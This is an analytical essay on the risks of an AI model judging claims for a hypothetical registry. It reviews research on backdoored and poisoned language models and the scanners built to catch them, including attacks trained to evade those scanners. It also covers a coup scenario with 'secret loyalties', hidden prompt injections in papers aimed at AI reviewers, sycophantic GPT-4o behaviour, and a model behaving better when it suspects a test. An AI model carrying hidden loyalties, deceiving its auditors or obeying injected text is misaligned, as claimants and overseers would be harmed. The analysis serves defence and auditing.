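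*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes the assumption that the tester has limited computing power. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes that result as covering one class of deep networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks but acknowledges that it does not prove full undetectability. None of this work shows that a deployed language model contains such a backdoor. The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model or constructs its weights, which takes far more power than poisoning some of the data.

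Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference matters a great deal. A backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. An attacker who can only poison labeled examples has to get the model to learn that rule from them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the poisoning works, the training procedure has learned the rule from a certain number of labeled examples.
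2. A defender who has the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.
3. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the poisoning won't work in the first place.

An attacker who only poisons labels can't create a backdoor that both works and is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Kaneko's experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this.

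Step 2 is the weak point for a registry. The defender needs claims that are known to contain the trigger, and the registry would have these only after catching some forgers. If the attacker used hundreds of poisoned examples but submits 20 corrupt claims a year, the registry might never collect enough. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, so it would be most useful in an investigation, once the registry knew something was wrong.

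### What scanners can find

Several groups published practical detection methods in 2026. The one that assumes least about the backdoor comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that models with backdoors tend to memorize the poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat fragments of its training data, and does this 510 times with different settings.
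2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's internal attention, the randomness of its output and the output itself change in the way that triggers usually change them.
4. It checks whether any of the ten highest-ranked strings makes the model behave very differently.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure computer code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

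The auditor needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does. In practice, the last step used one measure suited to fixed sentences and another suited to insecure code, so a scanner for judges would need its own measure. Detection would probably also be harder, because a trigger that forces a fixed sentence makes the output much less random, but a judge that answers only "accept" or "reject" has little randomness to lose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and can't examine models available only through a developer's online service. The company recommends it as one defense among several, not as a "silver bullet".

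Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from, without running the suspect model. It looks for a word to which the additional training has made the model unusually sensitive. To judge what is unusual, the auditor also needs about five clean models trained from the same starting point. The method correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, one with 360 million parameters, and flagged none of six clean models.

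Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knew which statistic it used and trained the models to keep that statistic low. The method failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Attackers can study a published scanner too, so its detection rates against attackers who don't know about it are probably the best it will achieve.

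*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking individual inputs to adapters, which are small add-on files that specialize a general model for one task. A registry might well use an adapter to turn a general model into a judge of deeds. The method measures how strongly parts of the adapter react to each input and blocks inputs that cause an unusual spike. In tests on 75 adapters for five families of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, it blocked 98.49% of the inputs that contained a trigger. To use it, an auditor needs the adapter's weights, a trustworthy general model, and a small set of clean prompts.

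| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Khilar | Obidov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it flags | Whole models | Whole models, with part of the trigger | Single inputs |
| Success | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 98.49% of inputs with a trigger |
| False alarms | None among 13 clean models | None among 6 clean models | A "small error rate" on clean inputs |
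| Models tested | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Two small models | 7 to 13 billion parameters |
| What the auditor needs | The weights | The weights, the trusted original and about five clean relatives | The adapter's weights, a trusted general model and clean prompts |

False alarms matter more when the scanner checks single claims, because there are so many claims. Suppose, for illustration, that LoRAScan flagged 1% of the registry's honest claims. It would flag about 10,000 honest claims a year along with nearly all of the 20 corrupt ones, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Reviewing the flagged claims would take about as much work as the random 1% audit, but they would include almost 20 corrupt claims instead of an average of 0.2. Even an imperfect scanner would therefore be a large improvement if the registry sent flagged claims to officials instead of rejecting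 them. This assumes the benchmark results carry over to a real attacker, who could buy the same adapter and practice against the same scanner.

A registry has one advantage over these auditors because it knows what a corrupt verdict would do, which is accept a false claim. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their auditors similar help by telling them what the backdoor made the model do. The auditors then had to work out what triggered it, and the trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed string. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success on two backdoored models that other researchers had published. Its method found phrases close in form or theme to the trigger, which could help an investigator narrow the search, although none of them set off the backdoor.

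The broadest assessment is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of TrojAI, a research program that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude that methods that examine only a model's weights work best on small models and become much less effective on large ones. Searching for the input that triggers a backdoor worked better but took far more computing. They describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, and they found no way to remove a backdoor and be certain that nothing remained. If the registry found a backdoor, replacing the model would be safer than repairing it.

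The program also found that models can develop backdoors that nobody planted. For example, an image model may learn that cows stand on grass and then make mistakes when it sees grass without a cow. The registry's model might learn from past cases that photographs with a certain company's logo are always genuine. A forger who discovered this could use the logo just like a planted trigger. The possibility of accidental backdoors would also make tampering harder to prove, because the developer could plausibly call a planted trigger an accident of training.

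### Has a widely used model had one?

The closest public case is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that became popular worldwide in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that the text ended up in the model's training data, and that users could then get around its safety rules. They call this a successful backdoor and stress that one person did it alone.

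Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't be certain that the planted text caused the behavior, and people have bypassed the safety rules of many models without planting anything. If the account is right, a widely used model carried a deliberate backdoor, though an outsider put it there and it didn't corrupt verdicts. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about insiders and governments, who could give a model a lasting loyalty that needs no trigger.

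In the other cases described here, researchers either planted the backdoor themselves or downloaded a model that someone had published as an example. These cases don't show that backdoors are common in real models. There is also little evidence that they are rare, because few people have the access and tools to look for them, and most of the evidence that the tools work comes from models far smaller than the ones governments would want to use. If the registry's model is closed, only the developer can run a scanner that needs the weights, and the developer is also the party best placed to plant a backdoor.

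## Who can control the model's verdicts without a backdoor?

A backdoor is most useful to someone who has no other way to change the verdicts. Several people at the invented registry have another way, and most of them would only need to use the powers of their jobs. The contractor who writes the system prompt can reword it, the company that runs the machines can load a different file, and the minister in charge can order a new version. The registry's security checks wouldn't stop them, because they are authorized to make these changes.

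### The operator who writes the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest layer to change, since an edit takes minutes and needs no training run. Suppose someone adds a sentence telling the registry's model to reject flood claims unless the family has a receipt for every damaged item. Insurers would save money, and many honest families would have their claims rejected because the flood destroyed their receipts too. The sentence would look like ordinary policy, so a colleague reading it would have no obvious reason to suspect that an insurer had paid for it.

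xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public incidents in 2025 involving the instructions for its chatbot Grok. The explanations in this table come from the company's own posts on X in May and July and, for February, from posts by its co-founder Igor Babuschkin.

| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A new line told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An edit told the bot on X to give a particular response on a political topic | A code update brought back old instructions, such as not to fear offending the "politically correct" and to match the tone of other users' posts |
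| Who or what xAI blamed | An employee, formerly at OpenAI, who hadn't asked for approval | An "unauthorized modification" by someone it didn't name | Outdated code, separate from the model itself |
| How long it lasted | Until users pointed it out; xAI gave no exact time | From about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May; xAI gave no end time | 16 hours |
| What followed | xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin explained the change on X | xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring | xAI apologized, published the lines it held responsible and promised to publish the new prompt |

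Outsiders can't check who made these edits or on whose orders, but they noticed the effects quickly. In May, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, and in July it praised Hitler. Both behaviors were public and bizarre. The February change was subtler, and users found it because xAI let them see the prompt. If the May edit had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it would probably have lasted longer.

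xAI said that the person behind the May edit had got around its review process for prompts. The July incident came two months after the company had started publishing them, so publication did not prevent it. A published prompt also helps only if it is the complete text that reaches the model.

At the registry, a wrong "reject" looks just like a correct one, and each family sees only its own verdict. Publishing the prompt would probably help more there than on X, because lawyers for rejected claimants would have good reason to read every change. Forgers would read it too, which is a real risk, but publishing tax rules carries the same risk.

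An operator who wants to help a friend may not need to alter the model, the prompt or the verdict. Some models often change their answer when rerun, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Wen and colleagues. Suppose a weak bid has a 20% chance of an "accept" on each run, independently of the others. An operator who can run the model ten times and keep the best result has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting an "accept". The verdict on file would be a genuine output of the approved model with the approved prompt. The discarded runs would come to light only if someone other than the operator held a log of every run.

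### The host and the official who picks the version

The host controls the machines, so its administrators can load different weights, alter a claim on its way to the model, or alter the verdict on its way back. The verdicts would still look normal to the registry's staff. With an open-weight model, an outsider who had the claim, the prompt and the settings could run the case on another machine and compare the answers. With a closed model, the host is often the developer or its business partner, and nobody else has a copy to run. Hardware evidence of which version ran could partly make up for the lack of an outside check.

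Whoever chooses the model version can use that choice to decide a case. Suppose the registry has five respectable candidates for its next model, and each has a 30% chance of accepting a particular pending bid. An official who quietly tries the bid on all five has a 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, chance of finding at least one that accepts it. (Real models tend to agree with one another more than this assumes, which lowers the figure.) The official can then recommend that model for its published accuracy, and both the losing bidders and the official's colleagues would see a routine upgrade.

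The registry can largely prevent this by deciding each claim with the version in force on the day it was filed. Hall similarly proposes naming the model before anyone bets. The official could still favor a type of claimant, such as large builders over small ones, but could no longer choose a version to get the verdict they want on a particular bid.

### The developer and secret loyalties

A developer can build a preference into the model's weights. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper on how a small group could seize a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider an extreme form of this, which they call secret loyalties. Coups have usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems loyal to the plotters replaced those people, this obstacle would disappear.

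The scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. A few insiders at an AI company, perhaps including its chief executive, train a model to advance their interests while it behaves normally in tests.
2. AI systems take over more of the company's research, so fewer human employees are in a position to notice. The loyal model also helps to train its successors and passes the loyalty on.
3. Governments and armies adopt the successors, which have passed the usual checks.
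4. The systems act for the insiders once they have enough power to succeed.

This scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has publicly shown that a deployed model has such a loyalty. Step 1 looks the most plausible today, given what researchers have trained models to do in experiments. The later steps depend on how far companies and governments let AI systems work without human supervision. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers have their models audited for secret loyalties and tighten internal security, so that no small group can secretly alter the training.

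A corrupt registry would need only a modest version of step 1. Its model might favor one building company whenever a bid was close. The model could identify the company by its name or usual subcontractors, so a scanner that looks for strange recurring strings might find nothing.

But frequent favoritism leaves a statistical trace. Suppose the company submits 200 bids a year and would win 25% of them, or 50, if judged fairly, but the loyal model raises that to 70. With fair judging, the company would win 70 or more in only about one year in a thousand. That would be strong evidence if auditors already suspected this company, but if they were searching through 1,000 companies of the same size, they would expect to find about one that had done as well by luck. The company's defenders could also say that it writes better bids, and the win rate alone couldn't prove them wrong.

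### Diella, Albania's AI minister

A government can use any of these powers, because it appoints the operator and signs the contracts. It can also change the law that makes the verdict binding. Parliament, courts and journalists may object, but only if they can find out what the model does.

In Albania, people have had trouble finding out who can control the verdicts of Diella, an AI system that began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it to his cabinet. IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that it would oversee all public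 procurement, meaning everything the state buys by tender. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, quotes Rama's promise that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible".

A human remains legally responsible for Diella. Tirana Times reports that the president gave Rama direct responsibility for it in the decree that appointed him. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September under which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. The politician whose government awards the contracts is therefore also responsible for the system meant to prevent corruption in them.

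Diella's known work is more limited than its title suggests. It guides people through public services on the portal and has delivered a speech on a screen in parliament. In February 2026 Shehu described it as still a chatbot, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told her that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. The actor whose face and voice Diella uses is suing the government. She says she agreed to their use only for the portal assistant, while the government says her claim has no basis.

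In Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, Rama describes an advanced effort to go further and put the whole procurement process "into the hands of artificial intelligence", with no humans involved in a very high percentage of it. He also promises that every step will be auditable and traceable. But as of August 2026, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

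On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralized purchasing. *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kiko, 2026) describes Diella's role as helping businesses, and *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second assistant called Gjoni will soon join it. According to Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike*, Rama said that everything passes through Diella, which could mean either that it assists users or that it judges bids. According to the news site 24 Orë, Rama is aiming for a procurement process run entirely by AI.

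AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, is at the center of a criminal investigation. In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest for its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, as Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported. They accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of leading the group. According to the prosecutors, the group chose winners in advance, used sham bidders and fictitious invoices, and forced competitors to withdraw their complaints. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors also suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death over his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

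Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports 19 suspect procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeals court later overturned part of the prosecutors' requests. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August.

As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged AKSHI's two leaders but had not indicted anyone, and no court had found the allegations true. In September, *Nga tenderët e AKSHI-t te komunikimet me SHISH-in* (2026) reported that the inquiry had widened to suspected links with the police and the intelligence service. Karçanaj was still under investigation on 12 October, when she reported to the prosecutors' office under a court order, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

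IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, although Pérez's headline describes Diella as caught up in the tender scheme. The allegations concern the people who ran the agency and don't include tampering with the chatbot. But the agency that oversees an AI system can change its prompt and software. If the prosecutors are right, some of the people with that power had a financial interest in who won tenders.

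The alleged methods also suggest that an untampered model might have made little difference. Gazeta Shqip reports a suspicion that officials wrote the criteria of some tenders to suit particular companies. If so, a model that applied those criteria perfectly would have chosen the same companies. A complaint that a frightened competitor had withdrawn would never have reached the model. Rama's promise of incorruptible tenders covers the evaluation of bids, but people can rig a tender before the evaluation starts.

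### Is a captured model worse than a captured committee?

Human committees are hardly a safe alternative. UMA's voters are a kind of committee, and a few large token holders dominate the votes. Humans also controlled AKSHI's tenders. The question is whether replacing people with a model makes capture easier, more damaging or harder to detect.

Suppose the registry employed 250 officials who each decided 4,000 claims a year. Someone who bribed one of them would control 0.4% of the verdicts, and would need more help to get a particular claim to that official. Someone who controlled the model's prompt would control every verdict from the next morning. Fewer people would also have to keep quiet. The scheme that prosecutors describe at AKSHI involved officials, businessmen and frightened competitors, any of whom could have talked. Davidson and colleagues worry about losing such unwilling witnesses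 across a whole state.

Uniformity also makes favoritism harder to see. If one of 250 officials accepts far more bids from a certain company than the others do, the registry's own statistics show the difference. When a single model makes every decision, the registry has no other decisions to compare them with, so a biased acceptance rate looks normal.

Kayser-Bril, of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that collusion is risky for officials and bidders, and that an unauditable AI system would remove much of that risk. Kayser-Bril's reason is that someone could interfere with the code or poison the training data to favor certain bidders "without leaving a trace". That is a fair description of a system whose operator keeps the only records and can edit them, but not of every system, because a changed prompt leaves a trace wherever someone keeps the old version.

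The best argument for the model is that auditors can have it decide the same case again. A committee's members remember the case and have a strong incentive to repeat their answer. Auditors could take the 200 bids from the suspicious building company, replace its name and other identifying details with those of a rival, and run them through the model again under otherwise identical conditions. In the example above, about 20 acceptances would turn into rejections. Better bids couldn't explain the difference, because the content of the bids hadn't changed. Auditors could do this for every large bidder in a few days, without waiting for a tip.

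The test has weaknesses. Irrelevant changes in wording can alter a verdict, so auditors would first have to measure how often swapping one ordinary company for another does so. A model loyal to a company might recognize it from details the auditors missed, or behave better when the input looks like a test. Real past claims with small changes should be harder to recognize as tests than invented ones, but a very capable model might still notice.

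Replay would also help to repair the damage. After removing a corrupt sentence from the prompt, the registry could rerun the year's million claims and have officials review only those whose verdicts changed. If 1% changed, they would have 10,000 claims to review. After a bribery scandal among human officials, by contrast, somebody would have to reread every suspect file. Replay works best when the corruption was in the prompt. If it was in the weights, the registry would need another model that it had reason to trust, and many verdicts would change just because the model was different.

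A captured model is probably worse than a captured committee if the people who control the model also control the records, but it may be easier to expose if they don't. To expose it, auditors would need the exact weights, every version of the prompt, all the claims, a log of every run, and a legal right to publish what they found. Some of AKSHI's tenders were state secrets, so the log could not be fully public.

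Responsibility is harder to compare. Prosecutors can arrest a committee member who takes a bribe, and that threat probably deters some people. They could also arrest a contractor who took money to put a sentence in the prompt, if they could show that the sentence was corrupt and not just bad policy. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, some people in the Western Balkans worry that politicians will use AI ministers as scapegoats for unpopular decisions. Albania's decree at least names Rama as responsible for Diella, but only an auditor independent of both his office and AKSHI could establish what he was responsible for in a particular tender.

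## How can an uncompromised model fail everyone at once?

Suppose the registry's model runs the weights its developer released, the prompt is public and the officials are honest. The model can still repeat one mistake across thousands of claims, or reason correctly from false evidence. It can also stop working or change while a whole country depends on it.

### The same mistake, thousands of times

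If the model gets 2% of its verdicts wrong, a much lower error rate than models had in the prediction-market tests, the registry still issues 20,000 wrong verdicts a year. Suppose for simplicity that all of them are wrongful rejections and that everyone applies again. If the errors were independent, about 400 people would be wrongly rejected a second time and about 8 a third time. But a model with fixed weights and settings gives the same answer to the same claim, so all 20,000 would be rejected again.

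A family could reword its claim or add a photograph, and this might work if the first verdict was close. It probably won't work if the model has learned something false, for example that photos from a certain cheap phone look doctored. Suppose 30,000 claims a year include such photos and the model gets half of them wrong. Those mistakes account for 15,000 of the 20,000 errors, and the error rate on all other claims is only about 0.5%. The registry could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy despite the 50% error rate on claims with photos from that phone.

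So the consistency that traders want from a model hurts a family that receives a wrong verdict. But inconsistency would help forgers. If each attempt to register a forged deed had an independent 2% chance of success, a forger who tried 35 times would have a 51% chance of getting it registered. The registry would have to limit repeat applications, including those from honest people.

Errors in real models do lean in one direction. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues of more than 1,400 papers submitted to two AI conferences. The study found that language models systematically overrated the weaker papers and judged the stronger ones more accurately. Errors like these don't average out over many cases, so a registry with the same tendency would keep giving weak bids an advantage at the expense of good ones.

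### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field has the same variety. They prove that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. People had usually assumed that it would do badly only after a shock.

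In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can use. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. The humans have accuracy θ_H and the algorithm has accuracy θ_A. The humans' rankings are independent, but firms that use the algorithm get identical rankings.

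The theorem needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Then for any human accuracy θ_H, there is some higher algorithm accuracy θ_A at which each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both would be better off if both used humans.

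An example using one of the paper's ranking models shows how this happens. Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two nearly useless. A human evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time.

| | Both firms use humans | Both firms use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given ranking puts her first | 57% | 60% |
| Chance that neither firm hires her | 11.6% | 12.7% |
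| Each firm's chance of hiring her | 44.2% | 43.7% |

When the algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas a second human evaluator might have corrected the first one's mistake. Neither firm can fix this by switching back to a human evaluator on its own, because its chance of hiring her would fall to 43.3%. The effect is small and disappears if the algorithm is good enough. An algorithm that ranked her first 72% of the time would leave her unhired in only 6.5% of cases.

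*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It calculates the largest possible welfare loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

Neither result transfers directly to the registry, which mostly rules on claims one at a time instead of ranking them. Overall welfare is also a poor measure of the harm there. If two firms overlook a good candidate, somebody else gets the job, but if the registry wrongly rejects a flood claim, the family loses its money and no other family is more entitled to it. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention this kind of harm separately, as the risk that one applicant gets locked out everywhere. The registry maximizes that risk because applicants have nowhere else to apply.

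Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that firms building on the same few models share a dependency that none of them can see on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that model developers, cloud providers and hosting platforms share only limited information, which makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely or most serious. A bank might use its own AI system to check the registry's verdict on a deed, without knowing that both systems run on the same model. Agreement between the two would then be weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

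### A map and a thermometer

A model can also follow its instructions perfectly and still give a wrong verdict if someone has changed the evidence. In two recent prediction-market cases, the disputed evidence came from a respected institution, though much about both cases is still unproven.

In the first case, Polymarket used the Institute for the Study of War's map of the war in Ukraine to settle a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. According to the institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map on the night of 15–16 November, and staff removed it before the next day's work began. The institute apologized but did not mention betting in its statement.

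404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* links the edit to betting. The map showed a Russian advance, the contract settled, and the advance then vanished from the map. The reported times don't quite match. 404 Media puts the change just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington and many hours before the night the institute names. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that people had bet $1.3 million on the contract and that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November. One unnamed source said the institute had fired the employee, but the institute didn't confirm this. Nobody has publicly proved who made the edit or why.

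The second case involved a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, which Polymarket used for bets on the city's daily high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports sudden evening spikes on 6 and 15 April 2026. On the 15th, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and was falling when the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Bets on the two days' contracts totaled about $1.4 million. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a $21,398 profit on a $119 bet and later deleted the account. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

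The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering, citing to DL News "physical findings" on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. Tampering is therefore a serious suspicion, but the April reports name no culprit and give no official account of the method. The popular theory that someone used a hair dryer comes from online forums.

No AI model settled either contract, and a better judge would not necessarily have helped. A model told to report that station's highest reading would correctly have answered 21.9°C. A model allowed to consult other stations might have noticed the discrepancy, but it would need a rule for when to overrule the official source, and traders would then argue about that rule.

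Evidence can also be wrong without tampering. Hall's essay for a16z crypto describes a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, with the payout depending on a federal agency's website. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency updated its site on the 13th, so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. Gensyn describes a 2019 case in which a faulty data feed gave a financial platform the wrong exchange rate for the Korean won, and traders exploited the error before the platform reversed the trades.

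The registry would have similar weak points. Suppose 400 families in one valley file flood claims, and the model checks each against the same river gauge. If debris knocked out the gauge before the water peaked, the record shows no flood and the model rejects all 400. Using the majority reading of three gauges would cut the error rate from 5% to 0.7% if each gauge had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, but the errors may not be independent, because a flood that breaks one gauge may well break the next one downstream.

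After the Paris incident, Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget, so a single instrument still decided the bets. The institute's remedy was more useful because its map now carries a note while staff are making edits and another when the day's changes are final, so a contract could wait for the final version. The registry could also wait for confirmed measurements, but families would then wait longer for their money.

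### Instructions hidden in the documents

The claimant's own documents are another source of evidence, and an attacker can put instructions to the model in them. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their scientific papers. A human reader would not normally see the text, but a program that extracted the paper's contents would pass it to the model. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers on one preprint site, where researchers post work before formal publication. The instructions ranged from a short demand for praise to a detailed outline of a favorable review. *Nature* independently found 18 papers,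 whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to *Smithsonian* magazine.

Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, because authors could have hidden instructions in the version they sent to reviewers and removed them before posting the paper publicly. But searches of four other preprint sites found none, and the count doesn't show that any of the 18 papers got a better review. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because the instructions consistently favored the author, and a real trap could have used neutral ones. ICLR, a major AI conference, treats a hidden instruction that produces a favorable AI review as collusion.

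Lin cites an experiment in which inserted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, the hidden instructions had no effect when the user asked the model for critical comments, so a carefully written system prompt may provide some protection.

Newer models were still vulnerable in early 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how ICML, another large AI conference, set the kind of neutral trap that Lin had in mind. The organizers hid text in every submitted paper instructing models to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. In tests beforehand, most of the leading models followed such instructions more than 80% of the time. A model might be less willing to change its verdict than to add two harmless phrases, but the result shows that text in a document can still steer a leading model without the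 user noticing.

The registry could catch the crudest attempts by comparing the text its software extracts from a document with the text visible on the page, as Lin recommends for journals. That wouldn't stop a claimant from visibly including persuasive text.

### Writing for the model

People will put more effort into persuading the model when a favorable verdict is worth more. Suppose a consultant finds a way of describing flood damage that raises the chance of acceptance by one percentage point. If the average claim is worth $20,000, the wording is worth $200 per claim. Research that cost $50,000 would pay for itself after 250 claims.

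The same research would be a much worse investment against the office of 250 human officials. A phrase that impressed one official would work on at most 4,000 claims a year, worth $800,000, and claimants couldn't choose who read their files. A phrase that worked on the single model would work on up to a million claims, worth $200 million. If the model's weights are public, the consultant can also test phrases on a private copy.

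Much of this would be legal. Gensyn warns that models tend to side with whichever account sounds more confident and may be more reliable in some languages than others. A consultant who knew this would make every claim sound confident, without anyone lying. Families who could pay the consultant would gain a small advantage over families who described the same damage in their own words.

Once claimants start to write for the model, the tests that the registry used to choose it also become less and less informative. Those tests measured accuracy on old claims, which people had written for human officials and which no longer resemble the new ones. The registry would need to keep checking recent claims against independent evidence.

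### When the model stops or changes

On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring tool overloaded the systems that manage OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT and the company's API were unavailable or badly degraded for more than four hours. If the hypothetical registry had depended on the API, about 500 claims would have been delayed. Most could have waited without harm, but a bid due that afternoon might have missed its deadline.

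British financial regulators already require banks and insurers to plan for interruptions. A firm must decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable and show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. Shelby objects that firms usually measure disruption by how long a service is down. A model may keep answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, because it is receiving new kinds of cases or the provider has changed something.

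In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software and machines that ran Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, though the service stayed up. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. Users complained, but Anthropic later acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed the problem.

Shelby recommends deciding in advance how inaccurate a service must become before it counts as having failed. The registry could set such a threshold, but detecting a modest decline would take a lot of checking. Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, and officials recheck 100 random claims a week. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would need to recheck about 1,400 claims, which would take 14 weeks. By then the registry would have issued about 2,700 additional wrong verdicts.

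Deliberate updates carry the same risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even though it had done well in the company's standard tests. Even an update that reduces the total number of errors introduces new ones. Suppose the old model gets 20,000 claims a year wrong and the new one gets 15,000 wrong, with 5,000 claims in both groups. The update corrects 15,000 verdicts but introduces 10,000 new errors. A family that lost its claim because of the update would have won if it had filed a week earlier.

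Hall would avoid this by fixing the model in advance, which makes sense for a contract that ends in three months. A land registry has to work for decades, during which parliament will change the law and forgers will get better tools. A frozen model's checks would still be based on the forgeries known when it was trained, and attackers would have decades to study its mistakes.

The registry may be unable to freeze a closed model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview on 27 February 2025, told developers in April that it would end their access to the model, and did so on 14 July. Ordinary releases have more of a guarantee than previews and usually last longer, but the company that makes the model still decides how long. The registry could keep its own copy of an open-weight model, though it would still have to update the surrounding software to fix security holes.

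The registry should probably update rarely, on dates it announces in advance, after running the old and new models side by side. In the example above, the two models would give different results on about 2,100 claims a month. Officials could check those cases before the switch for groups of people who fare worse under the new model. The registry could manage this once a year, but not every time a developer releases a new version.

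### Would a human office do better?

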